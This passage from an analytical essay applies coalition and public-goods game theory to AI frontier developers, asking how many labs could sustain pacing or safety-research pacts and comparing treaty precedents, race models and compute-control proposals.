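This keeps x below about 3.7, however large k becomes. With ten developers, a pact can hold all of them to an effort of about 3.5 each, when 10 would be best for them, and achieve 48% of the possible gain. With a hundred, it can hold all of them to about 3.7 each, when 100 would be best, and achieve about 5%. Modest terms therefore work well only when there are a handful of developers.

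Real treaties often look like this. Finus mentions the Helsinki Protocol, which called for the same 30% cut in sulphur emissions from every member, even though cuts cost more in some countries than in others. STACO's results also support the argument. When members adopted the lowest target that any of them proposed, one of the stable coalitions included Europe, China, India and a large group of other countries, and it raised the world's payoff to $2.7 trillion. The efficient design had produced no stable coalition.

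A weakness of the argument is that the members must leave the terms alone once everyone has joined. With five developers inside, each could raise its payoff from 10.97 to 12.5 if they all raised their effort to 5. They would be tempted to do this, especially if a new model had just frightened them, but the higher effort would make leaving worthwhile. Fixing the terms before anyone signs would help only if the signatories could not easily reopen them. Finus also concedes that developers starting without any pact might settle for terms so weak that a smaller, more ambitious pact would have done more good, although he thinks this unlikely.

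## Does having only a few frontier developers remove the limit?

Modest terms work best among a handful of developers, and the AI frontier may have no more than a handful. In theory, a stable pact is small both in absolute number (three members in the base model) and relative to the field. Having few developers doesn't raise the limit of three, but it makes three members a larger share of the field.

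### What three members can achieve

With five developers, payoffs total 5 × 4.5 = 22.5 without a pact and 5 × 12.5 = 62.5 in a full pact, so cooperation can add at most 40. A pact of three raises the total to 3 × 6.5 + 2 × 10.5 = 40.5, which is an increase of 18, or 45% of the possible gain.

The same steps work for any number of developers. When three developers sign, each raises its effort from 1 to 3, so total effort rises by 6 and every developer gains 6. A signatory's costs rise by 4, which leaves it 2 better off, while each of the n − 3 outsiders keeps the full 6. The pact therefore adds 3 × 2 + 6(n − 3) = 6(n − 2). A full pact adds n(n − 1)²/2. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the possible gain that a pact of three captures:

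12(n − 2) / (n(n − 1)²).

| Developers | Gain from a pact of three | Gain from a full pact | Share captured by three | Share captured if only two sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 12 | 18 | 67% | 28% |
| 5 | 18 | 40 | 45% | 18% |
| 6 | 24 | 75 | 32% | 12% |
| 7 | 30 | 126 | 24% | 9% |
| 10 | 48 | 405 | 12% | 4% |
| 100 | 588 | 490,050 | 0.12% | 0.04% |

A pact of three developers adds more when there are more developers in total, because more outsiders benefit from it. But the gain from a pact that includes every developer grows much faster, roughly with the cube of the number of developers. The share of that gain that a pact of three achieves therefore falls steeply, even as the total goes from three developers to six.

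The 100% in the top row is also fragile, because the third member does equally well by leaving. Any cost of membership, such as auditors' fees, would make leaving the better choice. The remaining two have more reason to stay, since each would lose half a unit if their pact ended. The last column is therefore the safer guide if membership has a small cost.

Environmental treaties give some reason for optimism about small groups. The FAO report concludes that cooperation among a few countries should be able to bring large gains, though this is "by no means assured". Its best example is the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911, which stopped the wasteful hunting of seals at sea. All four countries concerned signed it (Britain did so for Canada), one more than the base model allows. But the treaty also gave Canada and Japan a share of the pelts, let each signatory search the others' ships, and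 let any signatory end the whole agreement after an unresolved violation. Having only four players probably made these terms easier to arrange, but the treaty still needed them.

### Who counts as a player?

On the strictest count, there are three frontier developers. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reported in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top place on the group's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and that Google was closer to them than at any time since February. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, also counts three American companies at the frontier. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, refers to the four biggest labs, adding Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. If only American companies matter, a pact of three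 captures 100% of the possible gain in the base model when there are three developers and 67% when there are four.

Gul sees dozens of developers in China, in a group whose members keep changing. Adding only DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI to the four American labs makes seven developers and lowers the share to 24%. Adding Alibaba, MiniMax and the French company Mistral as well makes ten and lowers it to 12%.

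These percentages are for developers of equal size, so they probably understate what the three largest could achieve through joint research. In one year, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. This size advantage helps less in preventing accidents, because a company with a tenth of the budget may still be able to build a dangerous model.

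Estimates of how far Chinese developers are behind vary widely. Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models using data up to about December 2025 and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to 14 months.

Some measures from 2026 suggest that the performance gap between Chinese and American AI has narrowed. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-owned newspaper China Daily reported a figure of about 3% by October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, three points behind the best American model, according to the Korean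 report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026).

But models that are a few points apart on a general index can differ greatly in a particular ability. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model when it came out in July, and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). Yet Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% in a British and American government test of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity. The gap could also widen again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put it at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are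 under threat as models may fall behind*, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

The gap seems to be roughly half a year for the abilities that would most worry a safety pact's signatories. Whether a developer that far behind counts as a player depends on how long the pact has to last. If the signatories want to delay a release by three months, they can probably ignore that developer. If they want to keep everyone below some level of capability for two years, they have to consider every developer that could reach that level in that time. A longer pact therefore has more players, even if no new company enters the industry.

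### New rivals

But new companies can enter. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company were at or near the frontier. By October 2026, according to China Daily, a wider group of Chinese developers was increasingly matching DeepSeek's advances.

A pacing pact would give newcomers another reason to enter. If its members release better products more slowly, a newcomer can win customers the members would otherwise have kept. Catching up is also easier, because the frontier advances more slowly.

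The base model has no customers, but it can show how a pact makes an outsider's position more attractive. Suppose three developers have a full pact and a fourth company is deciding whether to enter. As an outsider, it would get 9.5 if the pact continued and 3.5 if there were no pact. If entering cost 5 and staying out of the industry gave it nothing, the company would enter only because the pact existed. It would then refuse to join, since a full pact of four would give it only 8. The original three's pact would survive, but it would capture 67% of the possible gain instead of all of it. The model's assumption that every entrant adds a unit of effort that benefits the others is too favorable to the newcomer, since a real entrant might add mostly risk.

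Slower leaders could also make entry harder, because followers learn from them. *America First*, an essay on open models, argues that Kimi K3 borrows something from American models, although Chinese teams have also invented techniques that American labs now use. If followers rely heavily on borrowing, a coordinated slowdown in the United States would probably slow open models elsewhere too. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, and it matters just as much for the argument that a country can slow down only by as much as its lead.

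### How much slowing can a lead pay for?

In September, Amodei (2026) argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he limited how far democratic countries could go without China. In the passage that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead and create a serious security risk. David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among those who highlighted the objection, on the day the essay was published, that any slowdown lets adversaries catch up.

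Amodei's limit is on how much a pact's members can do, while the limit of three is on how many developers will join. Even if every American developer signed and none wanted to leave, they could slow down only until their lead ran out.

A simple calculation shows what his limit assumes. Measure the lead in months of normal frontier progress and call it g. Suppose the leaders slow to a fraction s of their normal speed, while the followers move at a fraction h of that same speed. The followers then draw level after g/(h − s) months, as long as h is larger than s. With a lead of seven months and the leaders at half speed, the results are:

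| Followers' speed | Time until they draw level | Progress the leaders have given up by then |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 14 months | 7 months |
| Three-quarters | 28 months | 14 months |
| Half | never | no limit |

Amodei's limit is exact only in the top row, where the followers are as fast as the leaders used to be. This matters for his own plan because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A seven-month lead can't provide that much time if the followers keep going at full speed, but it can if they slow to three-quarters of that speed.

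tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, make a similar point without the formula. They ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. To answer that, they separate what Chinese developers can do with their own computing power, talent and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. Slower American progress would leave the first part intact but give them less to copy. They single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and would be relatively easy to reduce.

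Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic than Amodei. He argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times China's computing power, and that a lead of a few months matters less. Since research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, he estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times a Chinese rival's computing power might do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could then match the rival's pace at little more than half speed. If no other factors mattered, h would be about 0.53, and leaders at half speed could keep most of a seven-month lead for years.

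The record since 2023 suggests a higher figure. In Epoch AI's data, the gap has stayed near seven months on average, so the followers have been moving about as fast as the leaders and h has been close to 1. The difference may come partly from skill and partly from copying and knowing which methods already work. Only the skill would remain undiminished if the leaders slowed. How long an American pact could last depends heavily on the split, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of it.

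Parrack also warns that the lead could disappear overnight if a rival stole a model or copied the methods behind it. In the formula, g would drop to zero. He sees this as a reason to slow down, since the labs need time to improve their security. He also considers the danger that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not.

Calling it an American lead is also misleading, because each company has its own. The leading company could slow down for months before a Chinese rival overtook it. But if Kimi K3.1 Pro is fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, any American developer whose best model ranks below it is already behind, at least on that measure. A common slowdown is therefore hardest for the developers with the least room to slow down, and they may be the first to refuse.

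### Coverage without everyone

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that an agreement can work without every country in it. The team proposes an international halt to superintelligence development, which goes much further than pacing, but its argument about coverage applies to both. A coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could keep outsiders from training frontier models, even if those outsiders had not agreed to stop.

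The argument relies on how few companies make the necessary hardware. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the finest circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory the chips use. Outsiders' existing chips would also wear out or become obsolete. Coalition members would gather their own chips into monitored clusters so that outsiders couldn't rent them.

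This raises an outsider's cost of competing, which addresses the problem of entry. In the earlier example, the fourth company would stay out if entering cost more than 9.5. The proposal also includes rewards for joining, such as access to the coalition's computing clusters, and penalties for staying out, ranging from import bans to sabotage of prohibited projects.

But the coalition needs the right members. The MIRI team says these must include the United States and China. It accepts that a halt by the leading country alone would probably fail, because the second country would catch up and carry on, a view close to Amodei's. Its argument for partial coverage applies to countries with few chips, so it doesn't show that American developers could safely leave out Chinese ones. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone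 to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. That 10% has been enough for several Chinese developers to stay within months of the frontier.

The MIRI team also recognises that researchers might move to countries outside the agreement and that members might secretly send work there. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed for dangerous capabilities, although the team expects that a country with little computing power would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. That estimate is more plausible if followers depend heavily on copying frontier developers, because a halt would leave them with nothing new to copy.

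Models that people can already download are harder to contain. Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. An attacker doesn't need to match a cloud company's prices, so this risk remains even if, as the MIRI team argues, outsiders without many chips couldn't run high-end models at competitive cost. Controlling chips could do a lot to prevent the training of more dangerous models, but much less to prevent the misuse of existing ones.

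### Companies or states

Developers could not run the MIRI team's system because they can't impose export controls, inspect foreign data centres or ban imports, so the coalition has to be one of governments. Amodei also expects some forms of coordination between companies to need government support, and he leaves the agreement with China to governments. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) defines pacing by jurisdiction, within the United States or internationally. Anthropic's May 2026 paper on AI leadership in 2028 likewise describes a contest between democracies and authoritarian regimes.

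If the players are states, China's dozens of developers count as one player, provided the Chinese government can make them all comply, and a new Chinese company doesn't increase n. With two players, the base model gives each a payoff of 2 in a full pact and 1.5 if either leaves. The pact captures all of the possible gain, and both sides do better by staying, whereas the third member of a pact of three is indifferent between staying and leaving.

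This result needs more caution than the others because the base model leaves out rivalry, and two competing powers also care about which of them is ahead. If a government expects enough harm from falling behind, it might refuse a pact that makes both countries safer, or leave one when it sees a chance to win. Grouping companies under governments lets each government compel its own developers by law, but the agreement between governments still has to be self-enforcing.

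There may also be more than two players. The MIRI team wants Taiwan and the Netherlands in the coalition because of their place in the chip supply chain, and South Korea's memory makers seem nearly as important. If all three countries counted as full players, there would be five again. They are not equal to the two large powers, which could offer them trade or pressure them, but each could weaken the controls by continuing to sell to outsiders, and their companies would lose customers if they refused to.

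## Do safety research and pacing face the same limit?

The limit of three comes from a model that adds up what every developer does. Some safety work adds up this way, but a lot of it doesn't. If one laboratory publishes a reliable test for deceptive models, the half-finished tests in four other laboratories hardly matter. If four laboratories guard their models well but a fifth leaves its own easy to steal, the four can't make up for it by guarding theirs even better.

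The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished these cases in 1983, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with city walls. If a city's safety depends on the strength of a single wall, the builders' efforts add up (a sum). If the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, only the smallest effort counts (the weakest link). If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, only the largest effort counts (the best shot).

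### One discovery that everyone can copy

The best-shot case keeps the base model's cost of q²/2, but each developer benefits from the largest single effort instead of the sum. With five developers and no pact, one makes effort 1 and the others copy the result. The developer that makes the effort nets ½, and the others get 1 each. If all five acted together, they would have one developer make effort 5, worth 25 to the group at a cost of 12.5.

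If a pact of k developers gives the work to one member and splits the cost, each member gets a net payoff of k/2. A member that quits can still copy what the remaining k − 1 produce, and gets k − 1 at no cost. That is more than k/2 in any pact of three or more, so at most two developers stay. Free riding is, if anything, slightly worse here than in the base model.

But a best-shot task may not need a pact. Varian shows that the agent with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work and the rest free ride. A developer that gained five times as much from the discovery as the others would make effort 5 by itself. Effort reliably produces results in the model, but in real research nobody knows in advance which team will succeed. Several independent attempts are therefore worth more than one, and the task becomes more like one in which efforts add up.

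### One careless developer

In the weakest-link case, each developer's benefit depends on the smallest effort any of them makes. Any effort above that is wasted, so everyone matches the lowest effort, up to 1. An effort of 1 is also best for the group, because when all five raise their effort by one unit, each still gains only 1. Nobody is tempted to free ride, but the developers can still get stuck at a lower level, because a developer that expects a rival to be careless has no reason to be careful itself.

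In *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, Caparrós and Finus (2016) prove that identical players need no agreement if they settle on the best of these levels. When players differ, the one that wants the least sets the level for everyone. Any coalition that raised the level would have to include that player and make it worse off, so no such coalition is stable without payments, though with payments at least one always is.

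How large a stable pact can be depends on which developers differ from the rest. Suppose four careful developers gain 1 from each unit of the lowest effort among all five, and a fifth, careless one gains only ½. Without a pact, the careless developer stops at an effort of ½ and the others match it. A full pact would set effort at 0.9, leaving the careless developer 0.08 worse off and each of the others 0.12 better off, so the others could easily compensate it. But if one careful developer left, the remaining members would still choose 0.875, so the leaver would lose almost nothing and avoid its share of the compensation. The stable pact has two members, the careless developer and one careful developer that compensates it. They choose 0.75, which achieves 86% of the possible gain.

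Now suppose four developers gain 1 per unit and a fifth, keener one gains 2. A full pact raises the level from 1 to 1.2. If the keener developer left, the level would fall back to 1, so it has a reason to stay and pay the others, and all five can remain. But the pact increases their combined payoff by only 3%, compared with 25% for a full pact in the careless case.

Caparrós and Finus find the same pattern more generally. Coalitions are most stable when one player wants much more than the others and no player lags far behind, but the gains from cooperating are largest when a player does lag far behind. An industry with one careless laboratory is therefore hard to bring into a full pact, although a very small pact may achieve most of the gains.

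### Sorting the tasks

The table sorts some safety tasks by what seems to matter most for each. Few of them fit one kind perfectly.

| Safety task | What matters most | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for flaws in widely used safeguards | How many flaws all the teams find | Sum |
| Reporting accidents and near misses | How many reports everyone can learn from | Sum |
| Inventing a test for deceptive models | The best test that anyone publishes | Best shot |
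| Protecting dangerous models from theft | The developer with the worst security | Weakest link |
| Keeping unreleased models under control | The least careful developer | Weakest link |
| Slowing capability progress | Every developer's pace, or only the fastest one's | Sum or weakest link |

Pacing is the hardest to classify. If each developer's most advanced model carries its own risk, every month of delay helps and the months add up across developers. If the danger depends only on the most advanced model anywhere, the benefit depends on how much the fastest developer slows down, and the others' restraint achieves little.

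Research has its own complication because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, some safety work also advances capabilities, and some requires advanced capabilities in the first place. A pact that shares such work supplies a public good but also speeds up its members' rivals.

### Do outsiders make up the difference?

Leakage is the share of a pact's restraint that outsiders undo by speeding up. If signatories give up nine months of progress between them and outsiders respond by gaining three extra months, leakage is one third. In safety research, the equivalent is an outsider cutting its own safety team because the signatories are already doing the research.

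The base model has no leakage because its outsiders always choose 1. In models like Barrett's from 1994, further effort is worth less the more others have done, so outsiders cut back when signatories do more. Economists call such efforts strategic substitutes. According to Caparrós and Finus, outsiders' cuts in the standard sum model offset only part of what the signatories add, so total effort still rises.

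Efforts can also be strategic complements, meaning that more effort by one party makes effort more worthwhile for the others. Weakest-link efforts are complements up to the level that the least interested player wants. Research efforts can also be complements if shared tools and data make everyone's work more productive. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, models this idea and finds that cooperation can last if sharing adds enough to common knowledge, verification is easy enough and punishment is severe enough. The argument depends mostly on the first condition, which Young leaves to later work to test. The shared pool in the model also grows with members' technical capability, so the result applies as much to sharing capabilities as to sharing safety research.

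Under a pacing pact, an outsider might speed up to win the customers that signatories give up, or slow down because it no longer has to hurry.

### What the race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of this problem, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures the teams' enmity.

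Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so it costs ε/n. The two balance when

s = μ/(e·n),

and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e·n), or zero if μ is at least e·n. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), that is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

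This race becomes more dangerous when the teams know one another's capabilities. In the full-enmity example, that knowledge raises the chance of disaster to 67% for two teams and 83% for five. This result may not apply to a pact that relies on openness, because the teams in the example choose only once and can't use what they learn to respond to a rival's later moves.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the pace of capability research, which laboratories set by choosing how much of their computing power to spend on it. Each laboratory's research adds to the danger, and a catastrophe at any one ruins them all, but the first to finish has the best chance of a commercial prize. In Gan's main example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance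 of catastrophe. A common rule that is best for all three would extend this to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so these figures are not a forecast.

Gan also works out how rivals respond when one laboratory slows down slightly from a level start. They slow down too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory would keep without it, where N is the number of laboratories. Otherwise they speed up. With two laboratories, the rival always slows down. With three, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each laboratory would keep without it, and with five, only if it is more than 15 times that amount.

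The number of laboratories matters because a rival's restraint has two effects. It improves the other laboratories' odds of winning, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe. But in a crowded field, better odds also make each further month of lead more valuable. In Gan's main example, the two effects balance exactly, so the other laboratories don't respond to a small change in restraint. They do slow down in response to a large one, but only part of the way. In this model, leakage becomes more likely as the field grows.

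Research and pacing also affect each other. If safety research in Gan's example were 25% more productive and the laboratories kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories would respond by racing faster, so the chance would fall only to 66%. A research pact could lose part of its benefit this way even if every member complied.

There is a little evidence on how people respond. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players took their opponent's previous move into account, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, members of a pacing pact should worry most about outsiders that are behind.

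### A pacing pact among rivals

The base model can include this kind of competition with one more term. Let q be the amount by which a developer slows down, and suppose it loses 1 for each unit by which it slows more than the average of its rivals, and gains 1 for each unit by which it slows less. Its payoff becomes

(sum of all slowing) − q²/2 − (q − average slowing of its rivals).

A developer acting alone now has no reason to slow down, because its first unit of slowing brings it a benefit of 1 and a competitive loss of 1. In a pact of three among five developers, a further unit by one signatory brings the three a total benefit of 3. That signatory loses 1 in competition, but the other two gain ¼ each, because the average slowing of their four rivals rises by a quarter. The net benefit is 2.5, so each signatory slows by 2.5.

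| Five rival developers | Slowing of each | Total slowing | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pact of three | signatories 2.5, outsiders 0 | 7.5 | signatories 3.125, outsiders 9.375 |
| Full pact | 5 | 25 | 12.5 |

In the base model, the pact of three produced a total effort of 11, with each signatory choosing 3 and each outsider choosing 1. Rivalry lowers the total to 7.5. None of this drop is leakage, because the outsiders would choose 0 with or without the pact. If they sped up when the signatories slowed, the total would be even lower.

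The stable pact still has three members. With five developers, a signatory in a pact of k members gets 1.5625 × (k − 1)²/2 if it stays and 1.5625 × (k − 1)(k − 2) if it leaves. Staying is at least as good only if k is 3 or less. At k = 3 the two payoffs are equal, so if membership reduced a signatory's payoff even slightly, leaving would again be better.

In a full pact the competitive loss cancels out because every developer slows by the same amount. Each slows by 5 and gets 12.5, as in the base model. But leaving is more tempting, because a developer that leaves also takes business from the four that stay. It gains 6.25 by leaving, compared with 4 in the base model.

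The pact of three still achieves 45% of the possible gain, but the possible gain is now 62.5 instead of 40, because the developers do nothing on their own. So rivalry doesn't change the limit on membership, but it increases the gain that a small pact fails to achieve. Rivalry should affect joint research less, as long as the research doesn't divert too many people and chips from a developer's commercial work.

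Rivalry does more damage when pacing is a weakest-link task. Identical developers could all settle on an effort of 1 if they weren't rivals, but rivalry would lead each to undercut whatever level the others chose, so all would end up at 0. The encouraging results about weakest links therefore apply better to security, where a careful developer loses little business, than to slowing down.

### A cliff in a known place

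In the base model, each unit of effort reduces the danger a little. Some dangers, though, suddenly get much worse past a certain point. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, adds such a point to his pollution model. If total effort falls short of a threshold, every country suffers an extra loss, X.

Suppose five developers need a total effort of 30 to prevent a catastrophe that would cause each of them a loss of 20. If each makes an effort of 6, they just reach the threshold, and each gets a payoff of 12. A developer that cut its effort to 1 would cause the catastrophe and get only 4.5. So each developer will make an effort of 6 if it expects the others to do the same.

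But if each developer expects the others to make effort 1, it does the same, because reaching 30 alone would take far more effort than it would be worth. Each then gets −15.5. Economists call this a coordination game. The developers don't need to punish anyone, since, in Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces an agreement". They do need to agree on which outcome to expect, and a pact is well suited to that.

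The catastrophe has to be bad enough, though. With these numbers, avoiding it is worthwhile for the group if X is at least 0.5, but a developer has reason to cut its own effort unless X is at least 12.5. Between those values, the free rider problem usually remains. In Barrett's example with 20 countries and a threshold of 600, the two values are 50 and 420.5.

A member that leaves can end up worse off than a free rider would expect. Barrett assumes that the remaining signatories move first. In the five-developer example, the other four would cut their total effort to about 22.7, which is just enough to make the leaver fill the gap. The leaver's effort would have to rise from 6 as a member to 7.3.

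This depends on who commits first. If the leaver could commit to an effort of 1 before the others chose, the other four would do better to contribute 7.25 each than to let the catastrophe happen, and the leaver's payoff would be 29.5. Barrett recognises that his assumption about the order helps select the good outcome. A frontier developer that had publicly refused to slow down might be able to reverse that order.

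### When nobody knows where the cliff is

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 25 and 35. To be safe, the five developers must reach a total of 35, or 7 each. But if one developer does one unit less, the chance of catastrophe rises by ten percentage points, an expected loss of 2, and the developer gives up 1 in ordinary benefits. It saves about 6.5 in costs, which is more than the 3 it loses. Each developer therefore wants to cut back, and without a pact they all end up at 1.

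Their best joint choice is to do more than when they knew the threshold (7 each instead of 6), but when each acts alone, they do far less. Barrett reaches the same conclusion for climate treaties. In his model, uncertainty about where the catastrophe begins has this effect because a small cut in effort then slightly raises the probability of catastrophe instead of triggering it. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes no difference, because countries use the expected loss.

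In this example, five developers who are slightly uncertain about the threshold can still hold one another to complete safety, provided they know it to within about 1.9 either side of 30. Barrett and Dannenberg describe a similar limit on uncertainty, and their laboratory experiments support it.

Beyond that threshold, the full pact is again unstable. A developer that left it would get 30.5 instead of 10.5, because the other four would still find it worthwhile to remove the risk. If signatories move first, the stable pact again has three members, but it achieves more than the three-member pact in the base model. Signatories make an effort of 9 each, outsiders make 3, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 20%. None of the three leaves, because the other two would then give up. Having only five developers helps a great deal. Barrett also finds that an uncertain catastrophe can still encourage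 cooperation when there are few players, the loss is very large and there is very little uncertainty.

### Is AI more like a cliff or a slope?

The argument for a cliff is that AI might become dangerous suddenly, once its capabilities outrun the methods for controlling it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms in this position. A safety threshold advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the more advanced firm passes it. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. In between, either can happen, so the firms have to coordinate.

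Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, whereas in Gan's it leads laboratories to race faster. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can stay exactly at the threshold without risk, and the faster safety advances, the less they give up by doing so. Openness also makes pacing easier, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, but this result is more relevant to a pact whose members can react to one another. However, both firms in this model know where the threshold is, and there is no third firm that could free ride.

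Gan's model supports the other view. The danger rises smoothly with capability and with the speed of progress, and safety knowledge reduces it gradually. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three of the 18 months, but there is no threshold at which one more step decides the outcome. A laboratory that goes slightly faster adds slightly to the risk, and most of the added risk falls on others.

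AI may well have a threshold past which harm rises sharply, but developers don't seem to know where it is nearly as precisely as the example requires. A margin of 1.9 on a threshold of 30 is about 6%, and it is hard to say what 6% of a dangerous capability would mean. Agreeing on a red line doesn't solve this, because crossing it slightly causes no sharp rise in harm unless the line is at the actual threshold.

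Better measurement is a more attractive way to reduce the uncertainty. Barrett mentions research on warning signs that a natural system is close to a sudden change, though he cautions that they can miss real thresholds, give false alarms and come too late. Tests for dangerous capabilities could have the same faults. But an effective test is a best-shot good, so one developer could invent it and all the others could use it. If the test located the danger precisely enough, one laboratory's research could make a pacing pact hold among all developers.

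## Can conditional promises keep more developers in?

Developers could each promise to restrain themselves only if enough of the others do the same. Treaties do this with a minimum participation clause, under which the treaty binds no one until a stated number of countries have joined. Almost all international environmental treaties contain one, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015).

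Suppose the five developers of the base model draft a pact that takes effect only if all five sign. Each developer gets 12.5 if they all do. As under the unanimity rule discussed earlier, a developer that refuses stops the pact and gets only 4.5, so each one signs.

### Would the others really give up?

If one developer refuses, the other four get 9 each by going ahead without it, but only 4.5 each by giving up as the clause requires. A developer that expects this may refuse anyway, hoping for the 16.5 that an outsider gets from a pact of four. This is Barrett's objection to the gamma assumption again. Writing the threat into a contract doesn't answer it, because the four can always sign a new contract. Rivalry doesn't help either, since in the pacing example from the last section the four would get about 7 each by going ahead and nothing by giving up.

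The clause may still help by causing delay, because the four have to negotiate a replacement pact. Until they do, the refuser gets only 4.5. If developers value a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now, a developer gains by refusing only if the four have a new pact running within three rounds and that pact lasts.

A participation clause also usually governs only how a pact starts, so a developer could sign, let the pact take effect and then leave. To prevent that, the pact would need a second clause that dissolves it when membership falls below the minimum, but the remaining members would have the same reason to ignore that clause.

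### Choosing the number

Countries often agree to a minimum participation clause even when they plan to stay out of the treaty. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) explain this with a three-stage game. Countries first set the minimum, then decide whether to sign, then choose their policies. The result is a pact among only some of the countries, held together by the clause.

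The base model shows why an outsider might want a minimum-participation clause. With five developers and a minimum of four signatories, each of the four gets 9 if it stays and 4.5 if it leaves, because the pact then fails. All four therefore stay, and the fifth developer gets 16.5. Without the clause, the stable pact would have three members, and an outsider would get only 10.5. The fifth developer therefore has good reason to support the clause, as long as the clause doesn't require its signature.

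The signatories would rather set the minimum at five, which gives them 12.5 each. While nobody knows who would be left out, all the developers prefer five, because a minimum of four is worth only 10.5 to each on average. Once one developer has established itself as the reluctant one, it prefers four and will argue for it, so developers that want a full pact should probably settle the minimum before then.

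All of this assumes the clause is binding. In the three-stage game, countries can't go back to the first stage and lower the number after someone refuses.

### Expecting further departures

A developer might stay in even without a clause if it looked further ahead. When one developer leaves the full pact of five, a second gains by following it, and the departures stop once three members remain. The first developer to leave therefore gets 10.5, not the 16.5 it would get if no one followed, and this is less than the 12.5 it would get by staying.

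A pact is farsightedly stable if no member would gain by leaving, given the later departures that would follow. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, works out which sizes are stable when members can leave but not return. A pact of three is stable, but a pact of four is not, because the other three would stay together after a departure. A pact of five is stable because one departure would lead to another, while a pact of six is unstable because the remaining five would stay together.

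The payoffs from the base model give the general rule. Let s be the largest smaller pact that passes. A member of a pact of k stays if its payoff, n − k + k²/2, is at least what an outsider gets from a pact of s, which is s² + n − s − ½. This simplifies to

(k − 1)² ≥ 2s(s − 1).

With s = 3, the right-hand side is 12, so four fails (the left-hand side is 9) and five passes (16). With s = 5, the right-hand side is 40, so six (25) and seven (36) fail and eight (49) passes.

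Ray and Vohra's model predicts the same pact sizes up to eight, although its developers take turns proposing pacts. Developers left out of the largest pact can form their own, as two do when there are seven developers in total.

| Developers | Outcome with foresight | Payoffs | Share of possible gain | Share from a pact of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | all three together | 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
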